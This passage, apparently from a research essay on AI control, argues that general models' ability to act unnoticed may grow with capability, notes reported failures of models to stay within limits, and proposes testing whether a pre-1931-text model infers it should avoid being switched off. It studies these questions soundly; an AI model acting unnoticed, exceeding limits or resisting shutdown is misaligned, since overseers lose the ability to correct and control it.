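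Even if the first claim is right, it doesn't show that anyone has confined the models' capabilities. A model may be bad at acting unnoticed only because its general abilities are still too weak. If so, every improvement in useful work may reduce the margin of safety. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

### What general models can reveal about confinement

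Developers trained nearly all of these models to be general, and none of the experiments tried to make a persuader that lacked self-knowledge. Companies want an assistant to know what it is so it can answer questions about itself, and they want an agent to know which computer it is working on. We would therefore expect to find all three abilities in the same models whether or not the abilities share a mechanism. The failures to stay within limits are no better evidence, because they show what systems tend to do with capabilities they already had.

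A proper test would start with a model that has never read about computers. The model trained on text from before 1931 comes close. Researchers could train it to persuade people, measure how many points it shifts their opinions, and check whether it has any concept of being a program that somebody could switch off. If it doesn't, they could explain its situation in a paragraph in the prompt and see whether it draws the conclusion about its own goals. This would show how much information the model would need, whether from an attacker or by accident, to draw that conclusion.

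One paragraph might well be enough, because the conclusion needs few facts and many people in the old books plan ways to avoid being stopped. Even the cutoff would need checking, because Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rise up against their makers, premiered in 1921 and was available in English within a few years.
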